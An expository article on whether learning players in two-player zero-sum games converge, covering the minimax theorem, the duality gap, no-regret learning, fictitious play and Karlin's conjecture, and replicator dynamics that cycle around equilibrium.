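# Why learning agents in zero-sum games may never settle

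## What would it mean for two learning players to settle?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Chess is an example if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and so is two-handed poker when nobody takes a cut of the pot. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a solution. Each player has a way of playing that guarantees it at least a certain average payoff, and the other player has a way of preventing it from averaging more. In the theory of learning in games, players start without knowing the solution. They play the same game many times and adjust as they go, and the question is whether they ever stop adjusting.

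Two learners are harder to analyse than one learner in a fixed environment. Young (2016), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, attributes this to learning changing the thing to be learned. When a player exploits its opponent's habits, the opponent has a reason to drop them, and the first player then has to look for new ones.

### Two small games

A two-player zero-sum game can be written as a table called the payoff matrix. Each row is an action of the first player, each column is an action of the second, and each cell gives the first player's payoff. The second player's payoff is the negative of that number. For example, in matching pennies, each player puts down a coin, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

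| First player / second player | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +1 |

Rock-paper-scissors has three actions, with the usual rule that paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors.

| First player / second player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A player may also choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and "always heads" is just the special case that gives heads probability 1. In matching pennies, let x be the first player's probability of heads and y the second player's. The first player's expected payoff then works out as

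u(x, y) = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The first player's best response to y is any x that maximizes this number, and the second player's best response to x is any y that minimizes it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability 1/2. If y were above 1/2 in equilibrium, the first player's only best response would be to always play heads. But the second player's only best response to that is to always play tails, which would make y equal to 0, a contradiction. A symmetric argument rules out y below 1/2, and the same reasoning applied to the first player rules out every x except 1/2. This equilibrium is interior, meaning that every action of every player has positive probability.

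At the equilibrium, y = 1/2, so the factor 2y − 1 is zero and x drops out of the formula. The first player gets 0 from heads, tails or any mixture of them, so its own payoff gives it no reason to prefer even odds. Only the other player's play keeps a player at the equilibrium. If the first player drifted to 70 per cent heads, it would lose nothing until the second player noticed and began to favour tails.

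Rock-paper-scissors behaves the same way. A strategy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s earns p − s on average against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three payoffs add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, and the opponent can win on average by playing that action. This can't happen in equilibrium, because the opponent would play a winning reply, and the losing player could then do better by playing each action a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 0. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to play each action a third of the time, and there too each player is indifferent among all its actions.

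### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's result, the minimax theorem, covers every finite two-player zero-sum game. Suppose that the players choose one after the other, and that whoever chooses last knows the other's strategy. With coins laid openly on the table, choosing last wins matching pennies every time. If the player who goes first announces only its odds, and tosses the coin afterwards, the advantage vanishes, since nobody can exploit an announcement of even odds. The theorem extends this to all such games:

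max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

The left side is what the first player can be sure of getting when it must announce its strategy first, and the middle is what it gets when the second player must. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain the equality as meaning that the last mover has no advantage, though one would expect it to. The common number v is the value of the game, which is 0 in both of the games above.

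Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, state the minimax theorem as two guarantees. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a strategy that limits its average loss to at most v whatever the first player does. Together the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If a game has many equilibria, they all give the first player an average payoff of v, and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Games with more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, generally lack these properties.

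A linear program computes the game's value v and a pair of equilibrium strategies in a reasonable time, without any learning. Freund and Schapire give three reasons why a player might still have to learn: it may not know the payoff matrix, the matrix may be too large for a linear program, or the opponent may be weak enough that a player who adapts could do better than v.

### The gap

To say whether two learners are getting closer to equilibrium one needs a measure, and the usual one is the gap (in full, the duality gap). Take the pair of strategies in use, work out how much each player could gain by best-responding while the other stays put, and add the two gains:

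Gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

The current payoff u(x, y) cancels out of the gap because it enters the two gains with opposite signs. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) uses the same measure, and there a gap of at most ε implies that neither player can improve by more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

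In matching pennies the best the first player can earn against y is |2y − 1|, and the best the second can earn against x is |2x − 1|. So

Gap(x, y) = |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|.

At (0.7, 0.5) this gives 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The payoff there is 0, the same as at equilibrium, so we couldn't tell from the payoff alone that the players are not at equilibrium. A positive gap means that at least one player can gain by changing strategy. Here the second player could switch to tails and earn 0.4 a round.

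If it does, the pair becomes (0.7, 0) and the gap rises to 1.4. A smaller move, to (0.7, 0.4), raises the gap to 0.6. Every move from (0.7, 0.5) that profits the second player widens the gap. The gap would close if the first player moved back to 0.5, but the first player faces even odds and has nothing to gain from moving. This mismatch between the players' incentives and the move that would close the gap is already most of the trouble with learning in zero-sum games.

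(A zero gap removes only one motive for moving, an available gain. A player whose aspiration level, the payoff below which it counts itself dissatisfied, lies above the value could be at equilibrium and still try something else.)

### Four senses of settling

Researchers use "converge" to mean several different things, and much of their apparent disagreement about whether learning works comes from these differences in meaning.

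The weakest claim is that the gap of the players' average strategies, taken over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero. The averages then approach the set of equilibria, but they may keep moving within that set forever. A stronger claim is that they approach a single point in the set. The two claims are equivalent in matching pennies, where the set has only one point, but small changes to the game can make them differ. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) starts with a version that gives the first player 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, where the only equilibrium strategy is still even odds and the value is 1/2. It then adds a third action for the second player, which gives the first player 1/4 whatever the first player does. The value falls to 1/4, and every probability of heads from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes an equilibrium strategy for the first player. An average that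 drifted back and forth between 0.3 and 0.7 forever would always be an equilibrium strategy but would never settle.

A third claim is about the current strategies, which the players use in the present round. Last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current pair goes to zero, so all sufficiently late rounds are close to equilibrium. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, distinguish this from best-iterate convergence, which requires only that the smallest gap so far go to zero. Best-iterate convergence allows play to come close to equilibrium now and then and leave again. They also point out that, here too, a vanishing gap brings the strategies near the set of equilibria, but showing that they converge to a single equilibrium requires a further proof.

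Finally, one might want the actions themselves to stop changing. In matching pennies this cannot happen at equilibrium, because a player whose strategy is fixed at even odds still chooses at random each round, and its action differs from the previous one about half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, it differs about two-thirds of the time. In Moon's enlarged game, the second player takes its third action every time at equilibrium, while the first player has to keep randomising. Both players' actions can stop changing at equilibrium only if each player has an equilibrium strategy that uses a single action. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) likewise study period-by-period behaviour and long-run frequencies separately in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*.

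### Why the averages approach equilibrium

The first of these claims holds very widely and can be proved in a few lines using the concept of regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have outscored the player's actual play, assuming the opponent played the same moves. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies has shown heads in 60 rounds out of 100 and the first player has broken even. Always playing heads would have earned 60 − 40 = 20, so the first player's regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret rule is one that drives regret per round to zero or below against any opponent.

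Such rules exist and can be simple. Freund and Schapire analyse one that keeps a weight for each action and plays each action in proportion to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor, which is smaller for actions that would have lost more. With n actions and losses between 0 and 1, they show that the regret per round after T rounds is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.012.

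Now let two players meet, and write x̄ and ȳ for their average strategies over T rounds. Because expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, playing a fixed x′ against the whole sequence of the opponent's strategies earns the same per round as playing x′ once against the average ȳ. This gives

- first player's regret per round = max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ) − average payoff;
- second player's regret per round = average payoff − min over y′ of u(x̄, y′).

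Adding the two lines cancels the average payoff and leaves the gap of (x̄, ȳ) on the right. So the gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two players' regrets, divided by T. If both regrets per round go to zero, so does the gap. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove a version for networks of players and credit the two-player result to Freund and Schapire's longer article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The equation also shows that the gap shrinks exactly as fast as total regret per round, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses it to get a convergence rate for the averages. The minimax theorem follows too, because the two sides of von Neumann's equation can't differ by more than the gap of any pair of strategies, and no-regret play produces pairs with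 arbitrarily small gaps.

The argument never mentions the strategy in any particular round, and it could not, as a small example shows. Let the players of matching pennies take turns to best-respond, starting with both on heads. The second player is losing, so it switches to tails. Then the first player switches to tails, the second goes back to heads, the first goes back to heads, and they are where they began. In those four rounds each player has shown heads twice, won twice and lost twice. No fixed strategy would have done better, since against an even split of heads and tails every fixed strategy earns 0. Regret is zero at the end of every cycle, and the average strategies go to (1/2, 1/2), where the gap is 0. The gap of the current strategies is 2 in every single round, the largest that matching pennies allows. (Taking turns like this is not a no-regret rule, because a cleverer opponent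 would punish it. The equation only needs the regret on the path that the players in fact took.)

Each player in the cycle shows heads half the time and changes its action every second round, which is as often, on average, as a player tossing a fair coin. In the record of coins, only the regularity of these changes distinguishes the cycle from random play.

Even the best-known no-regret rules do not avoid this. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, stress that regret analysis cannot distinguish a system that comes to rest from one that cycles. They prove recurrence (almost every path of play returns repeatedly, arbitrarily close to where it began) for a broad family of such rules, run in continuous time, in games with an interior equilibrium. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) still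 describes no-regret rules such as multiplicative weights, the family of Freund and Schapire's rule, as known to converge only on average. Averages are enough for someone who wants to compute an equilibrium, but the difference matters to the players because each faces the other's current strategy. In the four-round cycle, an outsider who had spotted the pattern could take either player's seat and win every round, even though the opponent's average strategy is optimal.

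## Does a player who best-responds to the opponent's past ever settle?

The players who took turns at matching pennies reacted only to the opponent's current coin. An obvious fix is to have each player remember the opponent's past moves. George W. Brown suggested this in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and again in a 1951 paper, as a way to compute the value of a game. The procedure is now called fictitious play.

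1. In the first round each player picks any action.
2. Before every later round, each player counts how often its opponent has used each action so far. These frequencies are the opponent's average strategy.
3. Each player then takes the action that would earn most against an opponent who mixed in exactly those proportions. If several actions tie, some tie-breaking rule picks one.
4. Both players add the new actions to their records and go back to step 2.

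So each player wrongly assumes that its opponent draws from one fixed mixed strategy, when the opponent is adapting too. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players updated in turn, so the second already knew the first's latest move. Nearly all later work has them update at the same time, as here.

### Twelve rounds of matching pennies

Let both players start with heads, and let ties go to heads. The first player wins when the coins match.

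| Round | First player | Second player | Winner | First player's heads so far | Second player's heads so far | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | First | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | H | T | Second | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | H | T | Second | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | T | T | First | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | T | T | First | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | T | T | First | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | T | H | Second | 3 | 2 | 0.57 |
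| 8 | T | H | Second | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | T | H | Second | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | T | H | Second | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 11 | H | H | First | 4 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 12 | H | H | First | 5 | 7 | 0.33 |

The first player wins once, loses twice, wins three times, loses four times, and so on, with each streak one round longer than the last. It plays one side for 3 rounds, then the other for 7, and its next runs last 11 and 15 rounds. By round 10,000 it is in the middle of 283 heads in a row. The gap of the averages has fallen to 0.014 by then, so the averages are close to even odds, although the play looks less and less like coin-tossing. The gap of the current strategies is 2 in every round because both players always use a single action.

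The players can't stop switching, either. Berger notes that if the actions in fictitious play ever became constant, the repeated pair would have to be an equilibrium in single actions. Each player's average would approach the action they kept repeating, and the opponent would still be best-responding to that average. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium.

The players' combined regret explains why the averages converge and why they don't converge faster. By the equation in the previous section, it equals the gap multiplied by the number of rounds. In the table it is 4 from round 3 to round 12, and it stays at 4 until round 14. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) proves a lemma that explains this. As long as the actions just taken are still best responses after the averages are updated, the gap shrinks by a fraction exactly equal to the new round's weight in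 the average, so the combined regret doesn't change. It can rise only when a player's latest action is no longer a best response once that round is counted. This happens in round 15, when the second player is tied between heads and tails and the tie-breaking rule makes it play heads again. Once that round is counted, tails is the better response, and the combined regret rises to 6.

The way players break ties can therefore greatly change how fast the gap shrinks. Daskalakis and Pan give another example of play in effectively the same game (their payoffs are 1 and 0 rather than 1 and −1), in which a tied player always changes sides. Neither player ever overshoots, and the runs settle at four rounds each. The gap in matching pennies then falls as 2/t, far faster than in the table, although the players still never stop switching.

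### Robinson's theorem

None of this follows from the regret argument in the previous section, because fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. An opponent who knows the tie-breaking rule can predict the player's next coin and win every round, while always playing the better of the two sides would at least have broken even. Convergence between two players who both use fictitious play therefore needs its own proof. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proves that the gap of their average strategies goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, from any start, however they break ties, and whether they update simultaneously or alternately.

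Her proof is by induction on the size of the payoff matrix. She divides the rounds into windows of some long, fixed length L, lets a be the largest payoff in absolute value, and considers one window.

- Suppose every action of both players is a best response at some moment in the window. An action's running score (what it would have earned so far) changes by at most a per round, so all the scores must be close together by the end. Robinson shows that the combined regret is then at most 4aL, however long the game has already lasted.
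- Suppose instead that some action is never a best response during the window. Nobody plays it there, and deleting it changes nothing. The window is a stretch of fictitious play in a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds. If L is long enough, the combined regret grows by less than εL/2.

Summing over the windows since the last one of the first kind gives a total of less than 4aL + εt/2 after t rounds. Once t reaches 8aL/ε, this total is below εt, so dividing by t gives a gap below ε. Since this works for any ε > 0, the gap goes to zero.

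Robinson states no rate. One can extract one by following the induction down, as Shapiro did in 1958: for an m-by-n matrix the gap is at most of the order of

t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

For matching pennies this is t^(−1/2), which roughly matches the table. For a 10-by-10 game the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2^18, or 262,144, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls as t^(−1/2) in every game, so halving it would take only four times as many rounds.

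Other evidence made Karlin's conjectured rate of t^(−1/2) plausible. No-regret rules typically achieve this rate, and in 1998 Christopher Harris showed that the gap shrinks faster, at order 1/t, in a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, on games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking, also pointed to Karlin's rate.

### What became of Karlin's conjecture

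The same paper by Daskalakis and Pan contains the first counterexample. In its game, the first player gets 1 if both players choose the same one of n actions, and 0 otherwise. They construct a run of fictitious play on this game whose gap falls only as t^(−1/n). With three actions, the players go through stretches of the two-action game, and between stretches their counts return to a pattern from which another can begin. The n-action version nests the (n−1)-action one in the same way. The construction depends on someone repeatedly breaking ties so as to slow convergence, which Karlin's wording allowed. Daskalakis and Pan call the version they refuted the strong conjecture, and they left open a weak one, in which the players break ties at random or by a fixed order.

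For a while, new results supported the weak conjecture. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved the t^(−1/2) rate for diagonal matrices, where only matching actions have non-zero payoffs, provided that ties are broken in a fixed order. This class includes the game Daskalakis and Pan had used, so the slow convergence in that game came from adversarial tie-breaking. In 2025, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras, Sim and Wibisono extended the result to weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors, for players who start alike and share a tie-breaking rule.

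Later that year, Wang (2025) disproved the weak conjecture as well. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* gives a game with ten actions per player in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that convergence can be even slower. For every whole number k of at least 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). They prescribe the opening action, and every best response after it is unique, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence.

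| k | Actions per player | Gap falls as | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

It follows that no single exponent, however small, works for all games.

### How a game can slow its players down

Both constructions start from rock-paper-scissors. If both players begin with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they always choose the same action as each other. Wang records that they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on through the odd numbers. The first j odd numbers add up to j², so j runs take j² rounds, and t rounds contain about √t runs. An action earns 0 against itself, so the top score (the running score of the best action) can rise only when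 the players switch actions. It rises by about 2 for every three switches, so after t rounds it is of order √t. The gap is twice the top score divided by t, so it is of order t^(−1/2).

For a game to converge more slowly, its top score has to climb faster than this, which requires more switching. In rock-paper-scissors alone, players switch less and less often because their runs of the same action keep getting longer. The goal is to return them repeatedly to an earlier stage, when runs were shorter, while keeping the regret already built up. This is possible because a best response depends only on the differences between scores. The extra actions have to restore the earlier differences while leaving the scores higher overall.

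Wang's construction uses three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play moves between them in turns, and the payoffs between copies are chosen so that play in one resets the others. Near round t, a turn lasts about t^(2/3) rounds and adds about t^(1/3) to the top score. There have been about t^(1/3) turns by then, so the top score is of order t^(2/3) and the gap is of order t^(−1/3).

Abernethy and colleagues keep one copy and surround it with new actions, so they can repeat the construction efficiently. In the step from k = 2 to k = 3, cycle q proceeds as follows.

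1. The players run through stages q to 2q − 1 of the inner game, where a stage is one round trip through rock, paper and scissors and the runs in stage s last about 3s rounds each. This takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the top score by q.
2. One added action, the endpoint action, stays just below the leader during the whole stretch. Its payoffs are such that it overtakes exactly when the stretch ends. The players take it once, and this makes the first of the reset actions the best response.
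3. The players work through two groups of reset actions, three in each. The early group lowers the scores of the old actions, which keeps them out of play, and the late group lifts them again, until they stand to one another as they should at the start of stage q + 1. This also takes on the order of q² rounds. In the idealised version of the construction the top score stays flat throughout.

The next cycle begins at stage q + 1, whereas an undisturbed game would have gone on to stage 2q. After q cycles, the top score is of order q² and the number of rounds, t, is of order q³, so their ratio is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). The players go through the whole cycle just by best-responding, with their records never wiped and the payoff matrix fixed before the first round. The enlarged game can serve as the inner game of a larger one with its own endpoint and reset actions, which slows the rate to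 t^(−1/4), and repeating this step slows it further. The authors also checked the construction formally in Lean, a proof assistant.

These games are hand-built, and the theorem only describes what happens eventually, with constants that depend on the game. It doesn't imply that fictitious play is slow in a typical game with 76 actions. We still don't know which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, or whether games without ties can be as slow, for their size, as Robinson's bound allows. There are also faster variants for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium. Markakis and Santorinaios choose the weight of each new best response to minimise the gap, subject to a small minimum weight, and prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game. But this requires knowing the gap, so it only works for someone who can see the whole matrix.

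The damage is greater, I think one has to say, to an older use of the theorem. <br>

Daskalakis and Pan recall that Luce and Raiffa's classic textbook treated fictitious play as a plausible account of how ordinary players, trying to exploit each other's habits, might gradually reach equilibrium. That account is not very plausible, at least for games like these, because players need 256 times as much experience for each halving of the error.

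### Averages that never come to a point

By Robinson's theorem, the gap, which is the measure used so far, converges to zero. Moon asks whether the average strategies also converge. They do if the game has only one equilibrium. But in the enlarged matching pennies of the previous section, whose value is 1/4, any probability of heads from 1/4 to 3/4 is an equilibrium strategy for the first player.

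| First player / second player | Heads | Tails | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In fictitious play on this game, with ties going to heads, then tails, then safe, the first player's average share of heads is 3/4 after round 4, 1/4 after round 12, 3/4 again after round 48 and 1/4 after round 156. The swings between 1/4 and 3/4 never end, and each takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it.

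Inside the interval, the second player's best response is to play safe, which gives the first player a payoff of 1/4 whether it plays heads or tails. Each such round adds the same amount to the scores of heads and tails, so whichever was ahead stays ahead and the first player keeps playing it. Its average therefore moves through the whole set of equilibria and out the other side.

The average cannot settle at an edge such as 3/4 either. To stay there, the first player would have to keep playing three heads for every tail, which requires the scores of heads and tails to keep returning to a tie. But near 3/4, the second player only ever has reason to depart from safe play by playing tails, which rewards only the first player's tails. Each departure shifts the difference in scores further toward tails, and nothing near 3/4 shifts it back. Eventually the first player plays only tails, and the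 average moves away from 3/4.

Moon's theorem extends this to any zero-sum game that meets four conditions:

- neither player has a strictly dominated action (one that some other strategy beats whatever the opponent does);
- the first player's equilibrium strategies fill out a region of positive size, like the interval above, or a patch of the triangle if there are three actions;
- all of these strategies give every action positive probability;
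- the first player's average starts outside the region, which is automatic if the players begin with no prior beliefs.

The first player's average then cannot converge under any tie-breaking rule. The argument at the edge generalises because the second player has only one equilibrium strategy in such games. No mixture of its departures can give all the first player's actions the same payoff, since that mixture would be a second equilibrium strategy.

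Such games are special, because a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely has a unique equilibrium, and the theorem then does not apply. Multiple equilibria are more common when payoffs are whole numbers or have some other regular structure. Moon also gives examples that fall just outside the theorem's conditions and whose simulations are hard to interpret. In one, the equilibria form a line segment rather than a patch, and some runs of 10,000 rounds seem to settle near the middle while others keep drifting.

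### Knowing when to stop

A player in fictitious play only has to rank its own actions by how they would have done so far, so it need not know the payoff matrix. Without the matrix, however, it can't compute the gap and has to judge by something it can observe.

A player can't use its own actions to decide when to stop, since in matching pennies they switch forever. Moon considers perhaps the most tempting alternative, which is to stop once the player's average strategy has stopped moving. In the game above, a player who applied this test strictly would wait forever, although its average reaches the set of equilibria early on and stays close to it afterwards. A looser test can make the player stop too early. After t rounds, one more round can shift the average by at most about 1/t, so the latest change will eventually be small even if the average is only halfway through a crossing.

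A player who knows the matrix and has a record of both players' moves is much better off, because it can tell when to stop. An inequality in Robinson's paper places the value of the game, after any number of rounds, between what the first player's average strategy guarantees and the most the second player's average strategy can concede. The player can stop once the gap between these two numbers is small enough, even if the averages are still moving, and from then on choose each move at random with the probabilities in its average strategy.

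## Why do players who improve gradually circle the equilibrium?

Players in fictitious play jump from one action to another, and in matching pennies the gap of their current strategies never falls below 2. Removing the jumps does not make the players settle in this game. If each player instead shifts its odds gradually towards whatever is earning more, and the adjustments are infinitely small and continuous, learning becomes a set of differential equations. The players then move smoothly round the equilibrium but never reach it.

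### Replicator dynamics

The best-known equations of this kind are the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection. For each action a of a player,

dx_a/dt = x_a (u_a − ū).

- x_a is the probability that the player gives to action a, and dx_a/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- u_a is what action a earns on average against the opponent's current strategy.
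- ū is what the player's own current mixture earns, which is the average of the u_a weighted by the x_a.

An action gains probability when it does better than the player's average and loses probability when it does worse. Because of the factor x_a, a rare action's probability grows slowly at first, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

In biology the x_a are shares of a population. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield derive the same equations from a simple reinforcement learner, which remembers what each action has earned and favours those that have earned more. It plays many rounds between adjustments, so luck averages out. The learner doesn't need to know the payoff matrix, or even that it has an opponent.

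### One circuit of matching pennies

As before, x and y are the two players' probabilities of heads. Heads earns the first player 2y − 1 and tails earns it 1 − 2y, so the replicator equations become

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Whether x rises or falls depends only on y. The first player moves towards heads while the second player favours heads, and towards tails while the second player favours tails. The first player's own position affects only how fast it moves. So when the first player reaches even odds, it stops there only if the second player is also at even odds.

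Let the players start at (0.7, 0.5), the point where every profitable move by the second player widened the gap.

| Time | First player's heads | Second player's heads | First player's payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.08 | 0.58 |
| 3.28 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
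| 4.10 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| 4.92 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.08 | 0.58 |
| 6.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

The second player starts by moving towards tails, because the first player shows too many heads. This makes heads a losing choice, so the first player shows it less often. At time 1.64 the first player is back at even odds, but the second player now shows tails 70 per cent of the time, so the first player keeps moving towards tails. After 6.56 time units both players are exactly where they started.

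To see that they return exactly, consider the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). The equations give

- d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1),
- d/dt ln[y(1 − y)] = +2(2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The two rates cancel, so the product stays at its starting value, 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0525. At the equilibrium the product is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is its largest possible value, so the players never get there. The same is true from every starting point except the equilibrium itself. The players also never reach the edges, where one of them would use a single action, because the product is zero there.

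Close to the centre, where a = x − 1/2 and b = y − 1/2 are small, the equations are approximately da/dt = b and db/dt = −a. These describe motion in a circle, and one circuit takes 2π, or about 6.28, time units. Wider circuits take longer, and one that starts at (0.99, 0.5) takes about 12.1.

### Following the leader, less abruptly

The replicator dynamics belong to a larger family of rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Fictitious play follows the leader without any regularization, since each player takes the action with the highest running score. A regularized player does something similar but pays a penalty for concentrating on few actions:

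s_a(t) = s_a(0) + ∫ u_a dτ, taken from time 0 to t,

x(t) = the mixed strategy p that maximizes Σ p_a s_a(t) − h(p).

The number s_a(t) is the running score of action a, plus any initial bias s_a(0). The sum Σ p_a s_a(t) is what the mixture p would have earned. The penalty h, called the regularizer, is convex and usually lowest when all actions are equally likely, so it pulls the player towards an even spread. This keeps the player mixing while the scores are close, but as one action's lead grows, the player comes to favour it heavily.

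Each choice of h gives a different rule. One common choice is h(p) = Σ p_a ln p_a, the negative of the entropy of p. The maximizing strategy then gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives back the replicator equations. Freund and Schapire's multiplicative weights rule is the version that proceeds in rounds.

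Another choice is h(p) = ½ Σ p_a², which leads to what Mertikopoulos and colleagues call the projection dynamics. In matching pennies, a player's probability of heads is then 1/2 plus half the difference between its two scores, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. From (0.7, 0.5), the players trace an exact circle of radius 0.2. If they start further from the equilibrium, a player can play a single action until the gap between its scores falls below 1, and the path has kinks.

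### Low regret at a constant distance

These rules have very low regret, and for the replicator dynamics the proof takes one line. Dividing the replicator equation by x_a shows that ln x_a rises at the rate u_a − ū. But u_a − ū is also the rate at which the player builds up regret for not having played a all along. The player's total regret about action a after time t is therefore exactly

ln x_a(t) − ln x_a(0).

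A probability can't exceed 1, so total regret can't exceed −ln x_a(0). If a player starts with equal probabilities on n actions, its total regret never exceeds ln n (0.69 for two actions), however long it plays and whatever its opponent does. After time t, its regret per unit of time is at most (ln n)/t.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the same 1/t rate for the whole family, with a constant that depends on the regularizer. They note that this is much better than the 1/√t that such rules can guarantee in the worst case when they proceed in rounds. These players circle the equilibrium even though their regret falls this quickly, so low regret is not a sign of settling.

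On the circuit that starts at (0.7, 0.5), the first player's total regret peaks at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, halfway round and returns to zero at the end of each circuit. The second player's total regret never exceeds 0.34. By the equation that links regret to the gap, the gap of the average strategies after 100 time units is therefore at most (0.85 + 0.34)/100, or about 0.012, while the gap of the current strategies is never below 0.40.

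The same calculation explains why the distance from equilibrium stays fixed. To measure distance, take the relative entropy from the equilibrium strategy x* to the current strategy x,

D(x* ‖ x) = Σ x*_a ln(x*_a / x_a),

which is zero when x = x* and positive otherwise. Under the replicator dynamics, it changes at a rate equal to what the player currently earns minus what x* would earn in its place. When the equilibrium is interior, x* earns exactly the value of the game against anything. So a player who is earning more than the value moves away from its equilibrium strategy, and a player who is earning less moves towards its own. In a zero-sum game one player's excess is the other's shortfall. Whatever distance one player gives up, the other gains, and the sum of the two distances is constant.

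In the table, the first player is losing and moving back to even odds until time 1.64, while the second player is winning and moving away from them. Then they swap roles. For matching pennies, the sum of the two relative entropies is −½ ln[16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)], so it contains the same information as the product above. It stays at about 0.087 throughout this circuit.

Sato and colleagues give the general version, in which the players may learn at different speeds. If β₁ and β₂ are the two speeds, the conserved quantity is

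E = D(x* ‖ x)/β₁ + D(y* ‖ y)/β₂.

The conserved quantity is zero only at the equilibrium, so players who start elsewhere never reach it. Learning faster doesn't help. If the first player learns four times as fast as the second and they start again from (0.7, 0.5), the first player strays further from the equilibrium than the second. The first player's probability of heads still swings between 0.3 and 0.7, while the second player's now swings only between about 0.4 and 0.6.

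### Why play keeps returning

A constant distance from the equilibrium rules out convergence, but it doesn't determine the path the players take. In matching pennies, the pair (x, y) has two dimensions and the conserved quantity confines it to a curve, so the players must repeat the same loop. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has two free probabilities, so the pair of strategies has four dimensions. Fixing one quantity still leaves three, and the path could move through this space without ever closing.

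The recurrence theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues shows that play returns close to where it started, except possibly from a set of starting points with zero total volume. The theorem covers follow-the-regularized-leader in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, even if the two players use different regularizers.

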